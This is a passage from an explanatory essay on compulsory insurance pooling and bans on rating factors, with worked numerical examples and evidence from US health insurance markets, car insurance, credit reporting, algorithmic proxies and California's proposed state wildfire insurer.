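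The outcome thus depends on each group's elasticity, roughly the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1%. If both groups have the same constant elasticity, a common price covers more losses than separate prices when the elasticity is below 1, and fewer when it is above 1. Hao, Macdonald and colleagues (2018), in *Insurance loss coverage and demand elasticities*, extend this result to more general patterns of demand and any number of risk groups. They conclude that the conditions under which a common price covers more losses may be realistic in some markets. Elasticity estimates for American term life insurance, for example, run from about 0.4 to 0.7.

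Elasticities estimated from ordinary price differences may not hold when a price doubles overnight. A regulator also needs to know how both groups respond to price. In the strong-exit row, coverage falls even though the low-risk group's elasticity is below 1, because high-risk people respond so little to their much lower price.

Loss coverage also leaves out things that matter to buyers, such as peace of mind. The 100 low-risk people who drop out under moderate exit may have valued it as much as the 50 high-risk people who join. Thomas argues in *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* (University of Kent) that policy should rest on claims because they are observable and people's satisfaction is not. That is a good reason to use loss coverage, but not to use it alone. Compulsory purchase would cover every loss in the example at a price of $1,600, but it would also make people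 without dependants pay for life insurance they don't need.

### Five conditions

These arguments point to a test. Compulsory pooling is easiest to justify when all of the following are true:

- Classification mainly moves costs from one person to another, and does little to reduce losses or bring people into the market.
- The risk is not under the person's control.
- The law or the market can stop low-risk people from leaving.
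- Insurers cannot select the same customers by other means.
- Without affordable cover, much of the loss would reach other people or the state.

A regulator can check whether risk classification mainly shifts costs between policyholders by comparing losses, and the number of people insured, before and after insurers adopt a rating factor. Driving monitors would not count as mainly shifting costs, because most of their value came from safer driving.

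A useful test of control, from Avraham and colleagues, is whether the person can change the characteristic and whether changing it would reduce the losses. Age fails the first part. Credit scores may fail the second, since someone who pays off a credit card does not obviously become a better driver.

Keeping customers in the pool may require a legal duty to buy insurance, but sometimes a lender's requirement or weak sensitivity to price is enough. It is harder to stop insurers from selecting customers by other means, such as addresses, advertising or policy design. Chan showed why a health plan that must charge everyone the same has a reason to offer poor care for diabetes. A sign of this problem is a group of customers on whom insurers still lose money, and the remedy is risk adjustment.

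The effect on other people matters because low-risk payers should be forced to contribute only for a reason they can accept. A dog with an inherited disease meets most of the conditions for compulsory pooling, but its owner pays the vet's bill, and few people would want a law making other dog owners share it.

When a condition fails, it usually rules out one instrument but leaves others available. A common price needs compulsory purchase if people can leave the pool. If people control the risk, compulsory purchase may still make sense, but a common price does not.

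| | Genetic disease | House in a fire zone | Reckless driver | AI developer with a poor safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification mainly redistributes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Outside the person's control | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Exit can be stopped | Yes in health insurance, less so in life insurance | Mostly, through mortgages | Mostly, by law | Yes, if cover is a condition of operating |
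| No other way to select | Only with risk adjustment | No, if insurers may refuse houses | No, if insurers may refuse drivers | Unclear |
| Loss reaches others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A genetic disease

The gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, is close to an ideal case for compulsory pooling, because nobody chooses to carry it and charging carriers more prevents no illness. For some other conditions, charging people according to risk may even cause losses, because people who fear higher premiums avoid tests that would have led to earlier treatment. A common price with compulsory purchase and risk adjustment suits health insurance well.

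Life insurance is more difficult because people can buy as much as they like. Suppose five of 1,000 buyers carry a gene that gives them a 20% chance of dying during the policy, against 1% for the rest. If everyone buys $100,000 of cover, a common price raises the premium from $1,000 to $1,095. If each carrier instead buys $1 million, the premium per $100,000 rises to about $1,909. Avraham and colleagues note that people can hold several life policies and sell them to investors, which makes heavy buying more attractive. A ban on using genetic results up to a fixed amount of cover would protect ordinary buyers without encouraging carriers to buy very large amounts.

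American law does not consistently require insurers to pool risks that people cannot control. A 2008 federal law forbids health insurers from using genetic information, but Avraham and colleagues found that only six states banned the use of genetic tests in disability insurance.

### A house in a fire zone

The owner of an existing house cannot move it, but can replace the roof, and a builder can choose another site.

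Suppose a builder can choose between a safe site, with an expected fire loss of $300 a year, and a dangerous site, which costs $1,500 a year less but has an expected loss of $3,000. If premiums match expected losses, the builder chooses the safe site. If every house has the same premium, the builder chooses the dangerous one, and society loses $1,200 a year. Compulsory pooling is therefore not justified for new houses, or for the part of any premium that reflects the roof or the brush, which owners can change.

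The case for sharing the cost of location is stronger for people who bought before anyone knew the danger. Even for them, a permanently low premium works poorly because it raises the price of the house. At 5% interest, a subsidy of $2,000 a year adds about $40,000 to the price, so today's owner gets all the benefit. A payment to the current owner that shrinks over ten years would reduce the hardship, and the premium would still reflect the risk. Funding the payment from general taxes would also spare other policyholders, some of whom are poorer than the people they would be subsidising.

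### A reckless driver

A driver with three speeding tickets can slow down, and a higher premium gives them a reason to. Charging every driver the same premium would remove that reason. But crash victims did not choose the risk, so the law has good grounds to require drivers to carry liability insurance.

Some drivers go uninsured because the accurate price is more than they will pay. American states deal with this through assigned-risk plans. *Rate Regulation in the Auto Insurance Industry* explains that the companies in the ordinary market share the losses of the drivers in the plan. If a driver has an expected loss of $5,000 and the plan charges $3,000, other motorists make up the remaining $2,000. Those motorists get some benefit in return if the driver would otherwise have been uninsured. The plan should still raise the charge for each new offence and lower it after each clean year, since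 a flat $3,000 would give the driver no reward for improving.

An 18-year-old beginner is a different case, although the expected loss may be the same. New drivers don't choose their age or inexperience, so a common price is easier to defend for them, if it applies only until they have their own driving records.

### An AI developer with a poor safety record

An AI developer has more control over its risk than any driver has over theirs, and an accident could harm many people who never dealt with the developer. Under the test, cover should therefore be compulsory, but premiums should not be equal.

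Suppose four developers each have a 0.5% chance a year of causing $2 billion of harm, and a fifth has a 3% chance. The expected annual loss is $10 million for each of the first four and $60 million for the fifth, or $100 million in all. If they split the total equally, each pays $20 million. A safety programme that costs the fifth developer $30 million a year and lowers its risk to 0.5% would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. The fifth developer adopts the programme if it pays its own expected loss, because it saves the full $50 million, but under equal shares it saves only $10 million and does not adopt the programme.

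Nobody can yet estimate such chances confidently, and a poor record may be misleading because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more failures than one that hardly looks. If insurers charge by the number of reported incidents, they will reward the developer that looks least. A mutual insurer could avoid this by charging for missing monitoring and unresolved failures, which inspectors can check. Its members would share equally only the risk that inspection cannot assign to individual developers, such as the risk of a kind of failure that no developer has seen before.

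## What happened where pooling was imposed

Several governments have imposed pooling suddenly, or in only a few places, so researchers could compare markets under the new rule with similar markets without it. The longest record comes from American health insurance, where some states introduced a common price two decades before federal law added penalties, subsidies and risk adjustment.

### A common price without compulsory purchase

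In 1993 New York and New Jersey began requiring health insurers to accept every applicant for an individual policy and charge them all the same price, whatever their age or health, but neither state required people to buy insurance.

New Jersey's individual market grew at first, then shrank from about 186,000 people at the end of 1995 to about 85,000 at the end of 2001. *Community Rating and Sustainable Individual Health Insurance Markets in New Jersey* (Monheit, Cantor and colleagues, 2004) found that the market kept its high-risk customers and lost many of the others, while premiums rose two- to threefold. The common price was one cause. Another was that employers were hiring in those years, and many people moved to coverage through work. People healthy enough to take a new job are cheaper to insure, so their leaving also pushed premiums up.

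New York's individual market almost disappeared. By 2013 only about 17,000 people in the state bought standard policies on their own.

The same price rule applied to small employers in New York, and there the market held up better. Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, compared New York with Pennsylvania, which had no such rule, and Connecticut, which had a milder one. Cover among New York's small firms did not fall relative to the other two states, but customers moved from traditional policies to health maintenance organisations, which limit the choice of doctor and cost less.

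Clemens (2015), in *Regulatory Redistribution in the Market for Health Insurance*, studied more states over a longer period and found more damage. In the states that introduced a common price in the early 1990s, the share of people with private cover fell by about eight percentage points more than in comparable markets. Most of that loss had reversed by the early 2000s, and the recovery was largest where public programmes had taken in the most unhealthy adults. Private cover recovered partly because taxpayers took on some of the residual risk. In the driver example, if a public scheme took over ten of the twenty high-risk drivers, the common price for the other ninety would fall from $700 to $611.

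### Adding a penalty and subsidies

Massachusetts had required insurers to accept everyone at similar prices since the 1990s. In 2006 it passed a reform that fined most people who went without cover and subsidised those on low incomes. Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), in *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, compared the state's individual market with those of other states before and after the reform. They studied people whose incomes were too high for a subsidy, for whom the penalty was the main change.

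After Massachusetts began penalizing people for going without health insurance, the share of potential customers in its individual market who had cover rose by 26.5 percentage points, to nearly all of them. Insurers' average cost per customer fell by 8.7%, which means the people who joined were healthier than those already insured. Premiums fell further, by 23.3%, because insurers also accepted smaller margins. Hackmann and colleagues estimate the net gain at about $51 million a year, after counting the loss to people who would rather have gone without cover. The state also merged its individual market with the small-employer market in 2007, which probably lowered individual premiums too, so the penalty may not account for the whole fall.

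New York provides a second test, because its price rule stayed the same while the rest of the design changed. In 2014 the federal Affordable Care Act (ACA) brought penalties, subsidies and risk adjustment to every state. New York's common price had failed for twenty years, but it worked once healthy people had a reason to buy. The state's regulator approved individual premiums for 2014 at least 50% lower on average than in 2013, and about 370,000 people chose a private plan on the new state exchange.

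The penalty for going uninsured mattered less than the subsidies. Congress cut the federal penalty to zero from 2019, and sign-ups on the exchanges fell only from about 11.8 million to 11.4 million.

### The American exchanges in 2026

Congress made the subsidies more generous in 2021 and let the increase expire at the end of 2025. Someone earning one and a half times the federal poverty level paid nothing in 2025 for the standard plan used to calculate the subsidy, and pays about $82 a month for it in 2026. Someone earning $65,000, just above the 2026 income limit for subsidies, paid at most $460 a month in 2025, because the expired rules capped the payment at 8.5% of income. If the plan costs $690 a month, that person pays all of it in 2026.

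If the plan's price rises by 15%, the first buyer still pays about $82 and the government pays the extra $104. The second buyer pays $794 and, if healthy, has good reason to leave. A subsidy tied to income therefore stops most buyers from starting the cycle that emptied New Jersey's market, but taxpayers cover the price increases for them.

The departures in 2026 fit this account. *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, reports that people above the income limit made up 7% of sign-ups in 2025 but 48% of the decline. Adults aged 18 to 34 accounted for 46% of the decline. The average payment rose by 58%, from $113 to $178 a month, and would have risen further if many people had not moved to plans with less generous cover. The share in "bronze" plans, which have the lowest premiums of the main types, rose from 30% to 40%, and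 the average deductible rose from $2,759 to $3,786. Handel and colleagues predicted the same shift towards less generous plans in their simulation of a one-price market.

The drop in sign-ups understates the drop in enrollment, because some people who signed up never paid their premiums. The individual market, on and off the exchanges, shrank by 18%, from 25.2 million people in June 2025 to 20.5 million a year later, according to KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026).

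The federal health department credits the fall in enrolment to its crackdown on improper and fraudulent sign-ups, as Stonehill (2026) reports in *Obamacare Enrollment Falls by Nearly 3 Million in One Year*. The crackdown may well explain part of the fall. But false sign-ups should be most common where a plan costs the customer nothing, and people above the income limit rarely had such plans, so fraud controls are a weaker explanation for any losses in that group. They are also hard to square with New Mexico, which was the only state to replace the lost subsidies in full and the only one where paid enrolment did not fall, according to KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026).

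The market has not unravelled so far. In *Who Paid, and Who Stayed?*, Anderson, Chin and Cohen (2026) used data from insurers with about 80% of the market to estimate that average enrolment would fall by 17% to 26% over the year and that customers would be 2.9% to 6.5% less healthy on average, after allowing for age. If nobody new had joined, the people who left would have cost about 14% to 19% less than average. This adverse selection is mild compared with the three-to-one gap in the driver example. It would account for at most a quarter of the 26% average premium rise for 2026, to which medical inflation and past underpricing also contributed.

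The cycle could still speed up, and risk adjustment cannot prevent that because it does nothing about healthy people who leave the market entirely. Insurers have proposed a median premium increase of 15% for 2027, according to KFF's *Affordable Care Act* page.

### Banning one factor at a time

Banning a single rating factor interferes less with the market than requiring a common price, and no car or life insurance market has collapsed because of such a ban. The harder problem has been that insurers find other ways to charge the same people more.

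The European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could not set prices by sex, and the ban took effect on December 21, 2012. In Britain, the gap between what men and women paid for car insurance then widened. Men paid £27 a year more than women on average in 2012 and £101 more by early 2017, according to figures from the comparison website Confused.com reported by The Guardian. Many people had expected the ban to close the gap, because young men had paid much more than young women.

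Insurers could still price by car, mileage, driving record and job, and men on average have more powerful cars and worse records. Part of the wider gap may therefore reflect real differences that insurers measured more closely, or the general rise in premiums. *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'* (McDonald, 2015) tests for substitution more directly by comparing quotes for people in different occupations before and after the ban. For young drivers, prices moved in favour of mostly female occupations, as they would if insurers used job to guess sex.

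In 2017 Canada made it a crime to require people to take a genetic test, or disclose the results of one, as a condition of a contract, and its Supreme Court upheld the law in 2020. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries had modelled such a ban in 2014 and predicted that death rates among buyers of life insurance would rise by 36% for men and 58% for women, assuming that many people with bad results would buy large policies. Price rises on that scale do not appear to have followed. Few people had taken predictive tests when the law passed, so the experience so far is weak evidence of what would happen if most people had taken them.

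Britain limits the danger of large insurance purchases through a code that the government agreed with insurers. Applicants have to disclose a predictive genetic test result only for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000. Australia's insurers adopted a similar rule in 2019, with a limit of A$500,000 for life cover. The Australian government announced in 2024 that it would replace this rule with a legal ban on insurers using such results, and introduced a bill in November 2025.

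The British limit guards against people at high genetic risk buying extra cover, which has happened in the United States. In *Genetic Adverse Selection*, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2010) studied Americans from families with Huntington's disease and found that those who carried the gene were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help with daily life. The disease often leads to years of such care, so the cover is worth far more to carriers than to others. The effect on everyone else's premium was small only because the disease is rare.

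California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not allow car insurers to use credit scores, and private insurers still compete in all three states. Drivers there must buy liability cover or show that they can pay for the harm they cause, so those with good scores cannot easily leave the pool.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 study estimated that using credit-based insurance scores lowered the predicted claims cost of 59% of drivers and raised it for 41%. On average, it rose by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics. A ban on the scores would therefore raise premiums a little for most drivers and lower them by more for the rest. After Washington State's insurance commissioner barred the scores in 2021, drivers with good credit, many of them retired, complained of higher bills. A state court overturned the ban in 2022.

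California may also be an example of substitution. In 2019 its insurance department reported that discounts for certain occupations and educational groups went disproportionately to drivers in richer areas. The discounts sorted drivers by income, much as credit scores would, though insurers may have had other reasons for offering them.

### Lenders and employers with less to go on

A car insurer that loses a rating factor usually still has to sell to the same drivers, but a lender that loses information about borrowers can lend less, as happened in Chile after a change of law. In 2012 the country's credit bureaus had to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about 21% of all adults.

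Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants have a clean record and default 5% of the time, while the other 20 have a past default and default again 25% of the time. Once the records disappear, a lender with no other information would give every applicant a 9% chance of default. That overstates the risk of the first group and understates the risk of the second, as in an insurance pool with a single price.

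Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used machine learning to estimate how much the deletion changed each borrower's predicted risk, given the information lenders could still see. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. The second group was much larger, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%. The deletion most hurt poorer people with short credit histories and no defaults, because lenders had little other evidence that they were reliable. Liberman and colleagues estimate that the change left borrowers and lenders worse off overall.

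About ten American states have barred most employers from checking job applicants' credit reports, partly to help black applicants, whose scores are lower on average. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson compared these states with others over time. They found that after the bans, black job-seekers became about three percentage points less likely to find work, and those who were hired became about three points more likely to lose the job. They argue that interviews and other screening methods are less accurate for black applicants than for white ones, so credit reports had helped good black candidates stand out.

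Ballance, Clifford and Shoag (2020), in *"No More Credit Score"*, also found gains, with employment rising in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, mostly in better-paid jobs. But employers also began to ask for more education and experience in job advertisements, and the bans left young and black workers relatively worse off. The two studies measure different groups, so both can be right. The ban helps someone with a bad credit record and a degree but hurts someone with a good record and no degree.

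These bans took away information that some disadvantaged people had relied on. A ban on genetic tests has less of this effect where insurers would otherwise assume an applicant's risk is ordinary.

### When a model can work out the banned fact

Jobs were used as a proxy for sex, and years of schooling for credit reports, because someone thought of the connection. Swedloff (2020), in *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance*, argues that AI removes the need for a person to notice it. A traditional ban covers a factor and its obvious substitutes, but a learning algorithm can find a combination of permitted facts that predicts the banned one, even if nobody designed it to.

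The ban has less effect when insurers have a more accurate substitute for the banned information. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, insurers set prices by address because they could not use a test. The table compares them with an insurer whose model correctly predicts the test result for 90% of each group.

| | Price for drivers who look low-risk | Price for the others | Average price paid by the high-risk drivers |
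|---|---|---|---|
| Test allowed | $500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Test banned, insurer uses address | $643 | $833 | $738 |
| Test banned, model guesses the result | $527 | $1,192 | $1,126 |
| Test banned, no substitute | $700 | $700 | $700 |

When insurers can replace the banned test only with the driver's address, the ban achieves 95% of the $800 saving intended for each high-risk driver. When they use the model, it achieves 47%. The eight low-risk drivers whom the model misclassifies pay $1,192, compared with $500 if the test were legal.

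Regulators have tried to prevent this by inspecting what goes into the model. In 2019, New York told life insurers to keep data on race and other protected characteristics out of their pricing models and to explain why some customers pay more. Swedloff doubts that either demand will work, because an algorithm does not reason from causes, and an explanation that draws on thousands of characteristics is a rationalisation after the fact. Inspection is harder when models turn photographs and text into numbers for a pricing formula because, as Blier-Wong notes, a single number may have no identifiable meaning. A regulator can ban occupation as a factor but cannot tell which of several hundred such numbers carries the same information.

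Testing the prices themselves is more promising. The Federal Trade Commission did this for credit scores by adding drivers' race and ethnicity to its model of claims. The increase in predicted claims for African Americans shrank from 10% to 8.9%, so about a tenth of the effect came from the score standing in for race. The rest came from differences in claims among people of the same race. A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to test whether their algorithms and outside data result in unfair discrimination.

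Insurers can also build the model so that the substitute does not form. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, suggest including the banned factor when estimating the model, then setting prices as if everyone had its average value. Suppose address matters in the example only because more low-risk drivers live in the east. An insurer that estimates the effects of the test and the address together finds that address adds nothing once it knows the test result. It then treats everyone as having an average result and charges them all $700.

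But both remedies require the banned information. An insurer that may not ask for a genetic result, as in Canada, cannot check whether its model has learned to predict it. Lawmakers who worry about proxies may have to let a regulator or an independent body hold the data for testing, while still forbidding insurers to set prices with it.

### California's proposed state wildfire insurer

Banning a rating factor would not help an owner whom every insurer refuses. California may soon try a more drastic form of pooling. Jane Kim, elected insurance commissioner in November 2026, campaigned for a publicly run wildfire insurer. Under her plan, described in *New California insurance commissioner has a bold plan for state-run wildfire insurance* (Ding, 2026), owners would still buy home insurance from private companies, but the companies would pass the wildfire part of the premium to a state fund.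 That part is $3 billion to $6 billion of the $18 billion that Californians pay for home insurance each year. The fund would guarantee wildfire cover to every home and spend some of the money on fireproofing.

The plan is a public insurer that would accept everyone but still vary premiums with wildfire risk, so it would avoid rewarding people who build on dangerous sites. It would help owners who cannot find cover more than those who cannot afford it.

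#### The case for it

*Natural Disaster Insurance for All*, from Jane Kim's campaign for insurance commissioner, argues that private insurers can respond to rising risk only by charging more, dropping customers or picking the safest houses, and that none of this prevents a fire. If one fund covered every house, a better fire map would no longer help an insurer win customers from a rival. The fund would not need a margin against the winner's curse, and it would gain from a fire-resistant roof even when the roof protected the house next door.

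State research supports part of the case for prevention. The California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026), a study for the legislature, estimates that fireproofing 70% of the buildings at risk would cost $19 billion and would cut wildfire risk by 47% if the state coordinated the work, or 35% if it did not. But the state could coordinate the work without becoming the insurer.

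#### What it would cost

The same study examined a state wildfire insurer with compulsory cover. The main difficulty is that large fires are rare and enormous. Kim's campaign puts insured losses from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 at $30 billion, which is five to ten years of the premiums the fund would collect. The table shows the study's ways of paying for a roughly once-in-a-century fire season, with the costs spread over 13 million policies. The last entries in the second and third rows are rough subtractions from the study's other figures.

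| | Starting capital | Reinsurance, per policy per year | Charge on policyholders after the fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | – | Already in premiums | $7 billion, or $500–550 per policy |
| State insurer with full capital | $25 billion | None | About $6 billion, or $460 per policy |
| State insurer with reinsurance | $6 billion | $150–230 | $1–2 billion, or about $80–150 per policy |
| State insurer that charges afterwards | $6 billion | None | $25 billion, or $1,900–2,000 per policy |

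The charge is smaller under the present system than in the last row largely because national insurers pay most claims from capital that also backs their business in other states. A California fund would lose that spreading of risk. The study projects that total home premiums would exceed $20 billion a year if the fund relied on reinsurance, partly because, by its assessment, today's premiums are too low.

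Lloyd Dixon, a RAND economist who sits on the Earthquake Authority's board, told Ding that a public insurer need not make a profit and can borrow more cheaply. According to the study, the profit saving would be small. Private insurers now sue electricity companies whose equipment starts fires, but the state insurer would not. Electricity bills would fall, but the lost settlements would cost the fund about as much as it saved on profit.

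Reinsurance would also leave little money for prevention. If the fund collected $4.5 billion a year and spent $2 billion to $3 billion of it on reinsurance, the remaining $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion would have to cover ordinary claims and running costs before any fireproofing. Premiums would have to rise, or the fund would need other sources of money. Kim has said she will explore contributions from insurers, local governments and utilities.

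#### Other public insurers

Critics point to earlier public schemes, though each differs from the plan in an important way. The federal flood programme had run up $25 billion of debt by August 2017, but Congress had told it to undercharge, and Kim's fund would charge according to risk. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, objects in *State-run Wildfire Insurance Fund Won't Work, There's A Better Way* that the Earthquake Authority sells expensive policies with high deductibles and spends much of the money on reinsurance. But earthquake cover is voluntary, so it has to be priced to attract people who may see little need for it, while the wildfire fund would receive part of every home premium.

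The objection to Kim's foreign model, New Zealand's public scheme, is stronger. The scheme pays for the first NZ$300,000 of damage, about US$177,000, which suits earthquakes that crack walls. But wildfires often destroy the whole house, and the average Californian home is worth $755,000. Consumer Watchdog also argues that insurers would keep the reserves built from decades of premiums while the public paid for future fire damage.

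Consumer Watchdog's proposal would instead require insurers to cover any home that meets the state's fire-safety standards, and would offer them cheaper public reinsurance in return. Fireproofing a home would then secure cover as well as a small discount. The rule would do little for owners who cannot afford the work, unless grants came with it. Medders and Russell (2025) propose a third design, a public–private reinsurance pool that every home insurer would have to join. Insurers would keep their customers and share only the catastrophic losses.

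Experts whom KQED interviewed for *Could a Public Wildfire Insurance Plan Work in California?* (2026) were mostly sceptical, and as of October Kim's campaign had not published a detailed design. The fund's survival could depend on whether private companies are allowed to keep selling wildfire cover, which was still unsettled. The head of an insurers' trade group told Ding that he hoped they would be. If they are, those with better fire maps than the state's could draw away the houses that the fund overcharged, and the fund would have to join the prediction arms race or become a larger version of the FAIR Plan.
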